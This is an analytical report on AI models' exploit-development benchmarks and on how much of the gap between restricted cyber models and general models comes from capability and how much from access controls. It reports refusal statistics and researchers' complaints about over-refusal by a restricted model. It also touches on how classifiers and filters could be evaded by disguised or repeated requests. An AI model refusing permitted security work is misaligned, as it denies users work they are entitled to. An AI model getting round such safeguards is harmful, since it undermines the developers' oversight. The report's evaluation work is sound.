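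Mythos Preview built working exploits in 181 of the 250 trials, or 72%, and Carlini and colleagues report that it achieved partial control in 29 more. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash the model started from. When Anthropic removed those two and reran the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Overall, it used four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. Mythos Preview's success rate was more than seventy times that of Opus 4.6, but it could use only four times as many bugs. An attacker who needs only one way into a browser would care more about the success rate, while one who expects the best bugs to be fixed soon would care about the number of usable bugs.

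Sonnet 4.6 did better once the two most promising bugs were removed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic's researchers suspected that Sonnet could recognise these bugs but not exploit them, and had been spending its effort on them instead of on easier ones. If so, even picking a good bug to exploit is a separate skill from exploiting it.

### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into 16 capabilities in five tiers to show where a model got stuck, which a test that records only success or failure can't do. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. The model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that later fixed it. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one action.

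The test leaves V8's normal defences on. One of them, the V8 sandbox, confines the damage from a flaw to a limited area of memory, so a model must escape that area to take control of the whole engine.

A program grades every submission, with no human or AI judge. For the higher tiers, it sets random challenges that the model can meet only if it has the capability it claims. The submission must pass three rounds, each with a different arrangement of memory. In the main set of runs, 429 submissions contained fixed memory addresses that could work only by luck, and none earned credit.

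For each flaw, Lee and Brumley counted every capability that a model showed in any of three runs. The general Claude model they tested was Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each level. Tier 1 is the highest and contains two capabilities.

| Level | What the model did | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
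| Tier 5 | Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Tier 4 | Triggered the flaw | 37 | 24 | 27 |
| Tier 3 | Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 12 | 13 |
| Tier 2 | Gained some control outside the sandbox | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| Tier 1 | Redirected the program | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Tier 1 | Achieved arbitrary code execution | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In a second version of the test, the software running the model also sent it reminders, for example when it was about to stop early. Mythos Preview then achieved arbitrary code execution on 16 flaws, compared with 18 without reminders. Cheng and colleagues report that it succeeded on 21 flaws across both versions, so it exploited 13 in both, five only without reminders and three only with them. The number of flaws a model exploits in such a test therefore depends partly on how many attempts it gets. GPT-5.5 achieved arbitrary code execution on one flaw when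 Lee and Brumley ran it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests a much wider range of software. Of its 898 known flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs and libraries, 185 are in V8, and 193 are in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default it does not get the patch. It has two hours to run code on a target it should not be able to control.

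Each target holds a randomly generated secret that the model can read only through unauthorised code execution. The model might capture the secret through a different, easier flaw, so an AI judge checks the record of the attempt to determine whether the model used the intended one.

Testers can switch the target's standard defences on or off. The main test left them off. Each model then retried the tasks it had solved, this time with the defences on.

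| Model | Captured the secret | Used the intended flaw | Still succeeded with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Mythos Preview had 157 successes, about ten times as many as Opus 4.6, which had 15. The ratio falls to about six if any route to the secret counts as a success. The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and all of Opus 4.6's.

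Mythos Preview had a tenfold capability lead over Anthropic's other model in the test, but a much smaller lead over GPT-5.5, the best general model. Mythos Preview had about 1.3 times as many intended-flaw successes as GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to 12. The version of GPT-5.5 tested dates from 23 April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

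Wang and colleagues got these results through programmes for vetted researchers, which removed the outer filters. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 completed no exploits, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it took any action. For an ordinary user who asked in the same plain way, most of the difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have been a gap in access rather than capability.

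### Tests that start without a known flaw

Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. The company grades the worst crash the model can cause on its own five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control over what the program does next at tier 5. ExploitBench's scale runs in the opposite direction.

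Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it took complete control of ten programs. All ten programs were fully patched, so the model could not have been repeating a published attack on a flaw the maintainers had already fixed.

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, and only Mythos Preview achieved complete control. Some of that lead could come from finding more flaws to exploit. About one in 60 of Mythos Preview's crashes ended in complete control. At the same rate, the 250 or more crashes that Opus 4.6 caused would have included about four cases of complete control, but there were none. That suggests the models differ in exploitation as well as in search, although Mythos Preview's ten successes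 are too few to measure the difference precisely.

SCONE-bench measures, in dollars, how much a model can steal from simulated copies of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The model has to find a weakness in a contract and take as much money as it can. Anthropic developed the test with the research programme MATS and its own fellows programme. The original version had 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. For the spring comparison, Anthropic used 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026, the latest date covered by any of the models' training data. It gave each model eight tries at each contract and converted the proceeds to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

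Mythos Preview took about $35 million in simulation, around 75% more than the next best of Anthropic's models, and was the only one to exploit all 12 contracts. The dollar total depends heavily on which contracts held the most money, so it is a poor measure of how many a model can break. It also combines finding a flaw, exploiting it and extracting as much as possible, so you can't tell from it which of these improved. The test's main advantage is that the attacks are recent.

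Anthropic has also run most of these tests on later pairs of models. It reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5, a general model, on the Firefox, OSS-Fuzz, ExploitBench and ExploitGym tests.

### Why the gap is 1.25 on one test and ten on another

Mythos Preview scored about 1.25 times as high as the other model on CyberGym (83.1% against 66.6%) and about ten times as high on ExploitGym (157 against 15). CyberGym may have been too easy to show a large difference (a ceiling effect), so these scores don't establish that Mythos Preview's lead is larger in exploiting flaws than in reproducing them.

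Some ceiling effect is unavoidable because no model can score more than 100%. No model can therefore score more than 1.5 times Opus 4.6's 66.6%, whereas a perfect score on ExploitGym would have been 60 times Opus 4.6's.

The highest achievable score on CyberGym is also below 100%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and suspects that the test is essentially saturated, with the best models already scoring about as high as possible. The instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. When Anthropic accepted any crash, the strongest models caused one more than 95% of the time, so many of the recorded failures may be real crashes from the wrong flaw.

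ExploitGym's highest achievable score is also below 100%, because many of its flaws can't lead to code execution. Its developers told Epoch AI they thought 60–70% of the 898 flaws were exploitable with defences off, or about 584 at the midpoint, but nobody has a complete list of the exploitable ones.

A fairer comparison uses odds, the number of successes for each avoidable failure. If $p$ is a model's score and $c$ is the highest achievable score, the odds are $p/(c-p)$. The last column below shows Mythos Preview's odds divided by Opus 4.6's.

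| Test | Assumed ceiling | Ratio of scores | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 100% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| CyberGym | 95% | 1.25 | 3 |
| CyberGym | 85% | 1.25 | 12 |
| ExploitGym | 100% | 10 | 12 |
| ExploitGym | 65% | 10 | 14 |

With Epoch AI's 95% ceiling, the improvement in exploitation is still more than four times the improvement in reproduction. If CyberGym's real ceiling is about 85%, the two improvements are about the same size. The calculation also depends on Opus 4.6's score. Epoch AI lists it as 74%, following a later correction by Anthropic, and that score makes the gap on CyberGym even smaller.

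The ceiling effect casts doubt only on the claim that reproduction barely improved. It gives no reason to think the tenfold gap in exploitation is overstated, since neither model came near the maximum score on ExploitGym.

Better reproduction tests could help settle this question. Lee, Liu and colleagues built SEC-bench Pro from 344 flaws in V8, Firefox's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models they tested, reproduced 58%, so a stronger model could score much higher. The researchers did not test Mythos Preview, so the size of its lead on hard reproduction tasks remains unknown.

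Even a real jump in exploitation need not come from a new skill. An exploit takes many steps, and a model that fails at any of them may not produce a working exploit. As a rough estimate, if an exploit took ten steps, each as hard as a CyberGym task, Opus 4.6 would complete $0.666^{10}$, or 1.7%, of its exploits, and Mythos Preview would complete $0.831^{10}$, or 15.7%. Their actual success rates on ExploitGym were 1.7% and 17.5%. The match is partly a coincidence, because real steps vary in difficulty and ten is the number that fits best. Still, a moderate improvement in general reliability could produce ten times as many working exploits.

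ExploitBench gives some reason to think that more was involved. All its runs used the same flaws and the same limit of 300 turns. Every model in the table reached the faulty code on all 41 flaws, so the bottom tier can't distinguish them. But once the models had some control inside the sandbox, Mythos Preview escaped on 21 of 35 flaws (60%) and Opus 4.7 on none of 12, even though those 12 were presumably among the easier ones. If Opus 4.7 had been half as likely as Mythos Preview to escape on each flaw, it would have had only about a 1% chance of failing on all 12. Opus 4.7 did escape once in the version with reminders.

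Lee and Brumley also doubt that the general models just needed more time, because the models' failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit and some stopped with much of the budget left. The most likely explanation for the whole pattern is a real jump in exploitation ability, though CyberGym's ceiling makes it look more lopsided than it was. An attacker who wants a working exploit gets much the same uplift whether the model has learned a new skill or become more reliable at old ones.

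### Remembered flaws and missing defences

All the tests that start from a known flaw share a problem. The flaws are public, so a model may have read about them during training, and a newer model may have read more. Carlini and colleagues saw this when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of Linux kernel flaws and it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases.

ExploitBench's random challenges stop a model from copying a fixed address out of an old write-up, but not from recalling the general plan of attack. Lee and Brumley saw models recall techniques, much as a human expert would, rather than reproduce complete attacks, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

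Mythos Preview built an exploit for a V8 flaw that looks like original work. It worked almost every time, while the public exploits worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee had privately discussed the plan it used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and both had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview also led on the OSS-Fuzz targets, which were fully patched, and the SCONE-bench thefts, which happened too late to be in the training data. These two results are better evidence than the V8 exploit, and they make it unlikely that memory alone explains its advantage.

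The tests also give the model help that a real attacker might not have. ExploitBench supplies the patch, and ExploitGym supplies an input that triggers the flaw. This is realistic for an N-day, since anyone can study a published fix, but someone looking for a zero-day starts with neither. The results are therefore more relevant to attacks on people who are slow to update than to attacks on fully patched software.

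Missing defences make a similar difference. The Firefox test leaves out the browser's process sandbox, which is meant to contain an attacker who has already taken over the part that displays a page, so none of the 181 exploits would have taken over the computer of someone using the ordinary browser. Even on ExploitBench, which keeps V8's defences on, full success roughly amounts to controlling one browser tab and does not include hiding from security software or staying on the machine afterwards.

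### Unequal budgets and developers testing their own models

A fair budget is hard to define. ExploitBench gives every model the same number of turns, but an average run cost $204 with Mythos Preview, $51 with GPT-5.5 and $30 with Opus 4.7. The money spent on one Mythos Preview run would therefore pay for almost seven Opus 4.7 runs. ExploitGym limits time instead, which favours models that respond quickly.

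Extra time would probably not have helped Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues also report runs in which Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had six hours per flaw. Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 successes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. On this evidence, the two-hour limit understates the gap between the two models.

Scores also depend on whether a model persists and whether it refuses tasks. Opus 4.7 succeeded on only seven ExploitGym flaws, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, often because it decided that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped early. It might have succeeded on more if a user had urged it to continue. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds even with the outer filters off, so its score understates its ability too.

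The software around a model can also change its score. In ExploitGym, each company's models ran in that company's own coding tool or one it recommended. Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra instruction file. It isn't clear how much the file helped.

Anthropic ran both of its own models in most of the comparisons between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so readers mostly have to rely on its account of the CyberGym, Firefox, OSS-Fuzz and SCONE-bench results. Outsiders had a larger role in ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic gave its ExploitBench results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. The academics on the ExploitGym team designed that test, though employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also co-authors.

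ExploitGym's judging differed between models. For most models, two judges, one built on GPT-5.5 and one on Opus 4.6, assessed each success, and people resolved disagreements. Only the Opus 4.6 judge assessed the trials that Anthropic ran. Wang and colleagues had checked both judges against 58 attempts labelled by experts. The Opus 4.6 judge's only mistakes were accepting two of the sample's 28 exploits of the wrong flaw, which suggests that it wrongly accepts about 7% of such exploits. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, far too few to account for a tenfold gap.

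### Was the jump overstated?

Epoch AI found two reasons why GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger one that Glasswing partners received in April. Many of the first comparisons also used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. In the spring, some sceptics had cited the similar results, and the lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release, to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated.

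Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a major advance in exploit development and much better than GPT-5.5. The first conclusion is better supported than the second, because the two intervals overlap.

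The index is not fully independent evidence either. Much of the improvement comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-bench and a set of simulated networks run by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on the first three, so any bias in those results also affects the index. The Institute's results are the main outside check.

Epoch AI is much less sure about finding flaws. It knows of no test of pure discovery that the best models haven't saturated, so it looked at public records. Among 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing's usage credits were paying for much extra searching at the time, and an older model might also have found many more flaws with the same budget.

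The networking tool curl is Epoch AI's main example on the other side. Other AI tools had already scanned its code, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and if few flaws are left, even a much better model can't find many, which is the same ceiling problem that CyberGym has.

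Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test is better evidence that discovery improved, because each model had one attempt at every entry point and Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many crashes. But each attempt may have cost much more with Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI asks what each model can find for the same money.

Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in discovery is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Both depend partly on exploitation, because a model that builds a working exploit has shown that the flaw is real. Maintainers with a long queue of reports would save time on each one, even if an older model could have found the same flaws.

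## Direct comparisons of general and restricted cyber models

Anthropic and OpenAI have published scores for restricted cyber models next to scores for their own general models. These comparisons are easier to interpret than comparisons between different companies' models, because the two models usually run in the same tools and sometimes share the same weights. A low score for the general model can still mean that it either failed or refused.

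### Claude Opus and Claude Mythos

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 in April, a week after it announced Mythos Preview. The performance gap between the two models was almost entirely due to capability. Opus 4.7 scored far below Mythos Preview on ExploitGym even with the outer filters off. Refusals can't explain much of its ExploitBench result either, since it triggered 24 of the 41 flaws before it got stuck.

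Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives the same comparison for the next generation of models. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 without safeguards on every test, and on ExploitBench it ran all the models without safeguards.

| Test and result | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduced the described flaw | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz: caused at least a crash | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
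| OSS-Fuzz: could at least write to memory it shouldn't | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz: took complete control | 0 targets | 12 targets | 13 targets |
| ExploitBench: share of capabilities shown | 40% | 69% | 78% |
| Firefox 147: built a full exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

Opus 4.8 reproduced nearly as many known flaws as Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 built ten times as many Firefox exploits. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control but rarely managed to run its own code. This too looks like a capability gap, mostly in the last steps of an exploit, because a model that refused the task would probably have stopped earlier.

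The ExploitBench percentages are shares of the test's 16 capabilities, averaged over the 41 flaws, so 40% does not mean that Opus 4.8 built exploits for 40% of the flaws. Anthropic ran five trials per flaw with Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 but three with Mythos Preview, so it used a random three of the five to keep the percentages comparable. All the models had 300 turns. Reminders to keep going made little difference to Mythos 5, which averaged 10.75 capabilities per trial with them and 10.44 without. Mythos 5 achieved arbitrary code execution on more than half of the flaws.

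### Training a model to be worse at hacking

Opus 4.7 may be weaker at cyber tasks partly because Anthropic deliberately trained it to be. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning efforts to make it worse at hacking without affecting its other skills. The post doesn't describe the method or give a result.

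If this works, it resists jailbreaks better than a refusal or a filter, because a jailbreak can't bring out a skill the model doesn't have. But the developer also can't restore the skill for customers it trusts. On the same day, Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use Opus 4.7 for work such as penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems). Verification can loosen the filters for these users, but they still have the weakened model.

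The ExploitGym results are roughly what a successful reduction in Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities would produce. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, yet it exploited fewer of the intended flaws (7 versus 15) and captured fewer secrets by any route (9 versus 36). The difference in intended flaws exploited could be chance, but the difference in secrets captured is much less likely to be.

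But Opus 4.7 also tended to give up early. Training might have taught it to give up without removing the skill, so a persistent user could recover some of it. When ExploitBench included reminders to continue, Opus 4.7 still escaped the V8 sandbox on only one flaw, so giving up early explains little of its failure there. Anthropic has not published a proper test, which would compare two copies of the model, one trained with the reduction and one without.

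Any effect also seems to have been short-lived. Opus 4.8 built a full Firefox exploit in 8.8% of trials, which Opus 4.6 had almost never managed. If patching and exploiting improve together, as Carlini and colleagues found with Mythos Preview, a model trained to be bad at exploits will probably be worse at patching too. With Fable 5, Anthropic instead kept the underlying model's full capabilities and filtered the public's requests.

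### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so they have no capability gap. Anthropic didn't publish separate cyber scores for Fable, reasoning that the classifiers are triggered so consistently on cyber tests that Fable performs almost identically to its fallback, Opus 4.8.

The evidence for this is strongest on ExploitBench, where the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%). If they flagged the same share of Firefox attempts, and Opus 4.8 took over from the start, a Fable user would succeed in about 9.4% of trials, with 8.7 points coming from Opus 4.8 and 0.6 from the rare attempts that got through (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). A Mythos user would succeed in 88.4%. The 79-point difference comes entirely from access, but it is almost exactly the capability gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, because Anthropic in effect uses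 the classifiers to give the public an older model for these tasks.

On ExploitBench, the classifiers took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, so the stronger model did the early work before the switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, but a better test would have measured how far Opus 4.8 gets when it continues from 27 turns of Mythos-level work. The test requests were also undisguised, and someone trying to avoid the classifiers would disguise them.

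The access gap also depends on how the customer connects. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes automatically to the newest Opus model. Programmers who use the API, the interface for building Claude into other software, don't get this fallback by default. With the fallback, each improved Opus model reduces how much capability Fable users lose when a request is flagged, even if Anthropic doesn't change the classifiers.

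Security professionals who need more than Fable allows can use Opus 4.8 through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic recommends for dual-use work. They face fewer filters than the public but don't get the stronger model. The gap between these professionals and Glasswing partners is therefore mainly in model capability, while Fable users differ from the partners only in access.

Anthropic kept this arrangement in later versions. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that the generation with Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 also keeps its most cyber-capable configuration in a separate tier. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 outperforms Opus 5, but these are different models, so the capability gap between them does not measure Fable. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding flaws. Fable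 5.2, the public model, has the same weights, so it should have the same improvement behind its classifiers.

### GPT-5.5 and two models called GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI's first GPT-5.5-Cyber, the May preview, also differed from GPT-5.5 almost entirely in access, although OpenAI produced it by training. OpenAI described the preview as mainly more permissive, which is consistent with its CyberGym score of 81.9% (SiliconANGLE, 2026), compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

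In June, OpenAI replaced the preview with a version that scored higher than GPT-5.5 on all three of the tests that Neowin lists.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber, June version | Share of tasks GPT-5.5 would have to refuse for refusals to explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% | 4% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% | 10% |
| ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% | 34% |

Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the June version was "both more permissive and more capable". This is consistent with the May description, which applied only to the preview. OpenAI also said in May that more capable cyber models would follow.

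Since OpenAI changed both things at once in June, some of the improvement could come from fewer refusals. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-5.5 would have to refuse for refusals to explain the whole gap. It assumes that GPT-5.5 is just as skilled as GPT-5.5-Cyber, that GPT-5.5-Cyber refuses nothing, and that refusals fall evenly on easy and hard tasks. On CyberGym, GPT-5.5 would need to refuse only about one task in 23. But the preview was already more permissive and scored almost the same as GPT-5.5, so refusals probably weren't lowering GPT-5.5's score much on that test. The later increase to 85.6% therefore probably came mostly from greater capability.

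For refusals alone to explain the gap on ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 would have to refuse a third of the tasks. This isn't impossible, but OpenAI can't have left the default outer filters on, since Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 completed no exploits with them. Most likely, there is a real capability gap of up to 13.6 percentage points, though trained refusals may account for an unknown part of the measured difference.

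OpenAI may also have used a looser definition of success. Its 25.95% score for GPT-5.5 corresponds to 233 of ExploitGym's 898 flaws. Wang and colleagues credited the model with 120 successes through the intended flaw and 210 through any flaw, so OpenAI's number is closer to the looser count. A different time limit could also explain the higher score. Given these possible differences, OpenAI's 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and the 17.5% for Mythos Preview (157 intended-flaw successes) don't show that GPT-5.5-Cyber was more than twice as good.

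### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber

OpenAI's August test of how often its models answer high-risk security requests also included GPT-5.5-Cyber.

| Model and access | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The requests involve chaining several exploits, bypassing a login, gaining higher privileges on a machine, and other advanced tasks. OpenAI doesn't say how many requests there were. One sample request is for a Mac program that reads a browser's stored cookies without the system's usual permission prompt, and it doesn't specify whose Mac it is. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber helped. In May, OpenAI said that trusted access to GPT-5.5 would still block credential theft, and stored cookies can serve as credentials. For requests like this one, the company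 now seems to rely on vetting the user.

OpenAI built the set to measure how much less GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses, so it presumably chose requests that a general model would turn down. The 1.5% therefore doesn't mean that Sol rejects nearly all security work. OpenAI recommends Sol under Daybreak Blue to most defenders, for tasks including finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches.

GPT-5.5-Cyber was a restricted model but still refused more than two-fifths of these requests. Security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals, and OpenAI presents the rise to 95.0% as a response. A customer with the same vetting status can therefore get quite different levels of access from one version of a restricted model to the next.

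The capability results are mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding new zero-days and judging their severity, but Sol did better on the test of finding and writing up flaws. On ExploitBench, Sol under Daybreak Blue did best in the standard setting of 300 turns and used fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). With 600 turns, GPT-5.6-Cyber partly caught up. An organisation with a limited budget might get more working exploits from Sol, the general model, on such tasks.

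OpenAI ran each model at the highest reasoning level available to customers. At that level, GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length than the others, so some of its advantage on ExploitGym may come from the extra computation.

ExploitGym scores from before and after OpenAI rebuilt its version of the test are not directly comparable. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% in June. OpenAI then rebuilt the test in more secure, isolated environments, and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% on the new version. When OpenAI ran both models on that version, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher.

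### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

The general GPT-6 model was already strong at exploitation. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. OpenAI limited the public model to defensive tasks at launch and blocked exploit creation, according to the same article, so ordinary customers could not have reproduced those scores.

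GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra with further training for security research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym. That is 6.1 points more than Astra. If OpenAI ran both models on all 898 flaws, GPT-6 Cyber exploited about 55 more, which is too many to be due to chance. But the two scores come from announcements two months apart, and the models may have had different budgets.

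ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the known flaws and Astra found 32% in a test of attacking websites without seeing their source code. These scores don't show how often Astra refused. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber usually leads even when Astra doesn't refuse, but that comparison covers only the tasks Astra attempts. If Astra mostly refuses the dangerous tasks, the comparison leaves out the ones that matter most for misuse.

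Astra refused every task in RemoteExploitBench. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* says that the test's targets included GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins, which many companies use to store code, hold data and build software. GPT-6 Cyber scored 95% and failed only one task, so the test must have had about 20 tasks.

OpenAI also announced that GPT-6 Cyber had built working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same testing system. Because this compares a new restricted model with an older general one, much of the improvement could come from the difference between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Astra's result would be needed to tell whether it does. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* adds that the company's results have had limited independent verification so far.

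GPT-6 Cyber is permissive about the kind of work it will do but stricter about which systems it targets. One version of ExploitGym puts a vulnerable service within the model's reach but outside the permitted scope. GPT-6 Cyber left the service alone in 99.93% of tests without any special safety instructions, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. This behavior protects honest customers from accidents, but it does much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because a customer can list a victim's systems as permitted targets.

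### Splitting a gap into capability and access

What a user obtains is roughly the chance that the model answers multiplied by the chance that the answer works. Let $a_R$ and $a_G$ be the shares of requests that the restricted and general models answer, and $s_R$ and $s_G$ the shares of those answers that succeed. If a refusal leaves the user with nothing, the total gap is

$$a_R s_R - a_G s_G = a_R(s_R - s_G) + (a_R - a_G)\,s_G.$$

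The first term on the right is the part due to capability, and the second is the part due to access. Unlike the water-company calculation, this version accounts for refusals by the restricted model too, since GPT-5.5-Cyber often refused.

Suppose that one security tester sends 100 requests to the restricted model and another sends 100 to the general model. The restricted model answers 95 and the general model answers two, as in OpenAI's test. We use invented success rates and assume that 60% of the restricted model's answers work and 50% of the general model's do. The first tester then gets 57 working answers and the second gets one.

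If the developer trained the general model to answer 95 requests without making it more skilled, the second tester would get 47.5 working answers, 46.5 more than before. Those 46.5 are the part of the gap due to access, and the other 9.5 are due to capability. So a model can be clearly better at its job, as the restricted one is here, while refusals still account for 83% of the difference users notice.

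The result depends on the order of the calculation. If the developer first raised the general model's success rate to 60%, the second tester would gain only 0.2 of an answer, because the model would still refuse 98 requests. Access would then seem to explain nearly all of the gap between the models. Equalizing refusals first is more useful because it shows how much of a lead the restricted model would keep if both models refused equally often.

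A model's willingness to answer varies from one set of requests to another. This is the main problem with replacing the invented success rates with published ones, for example by multiplying Sol's 2.0% by its score on an exploit test. Under Daybreak Blue, Sol answered almost none of OpenAI's advanced requests but did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, which asks for complete exploits. The multiplication would have predicted almost no success for Sol on ExploitBench.

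Benchmark scores may also already account for refusals. If OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as failures on the website test, the 32% is an estimate of $a_G s_G$, and multiplying it by an answer rate would count the refusals twice. A model's success rate on the requests it accepts also may not apply to those it refuses, which could be harder or easier.

Real users can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of getting an answer, 50 attempts would produce at least one answer 53% of the time. In practice, attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to refuse the same request repeatedly and the developer may ban the account. Even so, a single-attempt refusal rate probably overstates how much refusals hinder a determined person.

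A developer could avoid these problems by giving both models the same tasks and budget and publishing how many tasks each model refused, tried but failed, and completed. The developer could then repeat the test with a version of the general model trained not to refuse.

### Did the gap move from capability to access?

Published scores give a rough answer for some pairs. The last column below shows the percentage of the restricted model's score that an outsider would still lack after bypassing every safeguard on the general model. A high percentage means the gap is mostly due to capability rather than safeguards.

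| 2026 | Restricted and general model | Test | Restricted | General | Still lacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | ExploitGym, intended flaw | 17.5% | 1.7% | 90% |
| April | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | ExploitGym, intended flaw | 17.5% | 0.8% | 96% |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber (preview) and GPT-5.5 | CyberGym | 81.9% | 81.8% | About 0% |
| June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Firefox 147 | 88.4% | 88.4% (same weights) | 0% |
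| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber (full version) and GPT-5.5 | ExploitGym | 39.5% | 25.95% | 34% |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra | ExploitGym | 48.5% | 42.4% | 13% |

The rows use different tests and conditions, so their raw scores aren't comparable. The percentages for OpenAI's pairs may also be too high, because any trained refusals would make the general model look less capable than it is.

The gap between Anthropic's public and restricted models shifted from capability to access in a single step. In April, the best public Claude model could barely write exploits. From June, the best public model could write them as well as Mythos 5, but classifiers restricted that use. OpenAI's pairs don't follow a steady trend. Its first restricted model differed from the general model almost entirely in being more permissive. OpenAI added capability to the restricted model in June, but by November its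 lead was modest compared with what the general model could already do.

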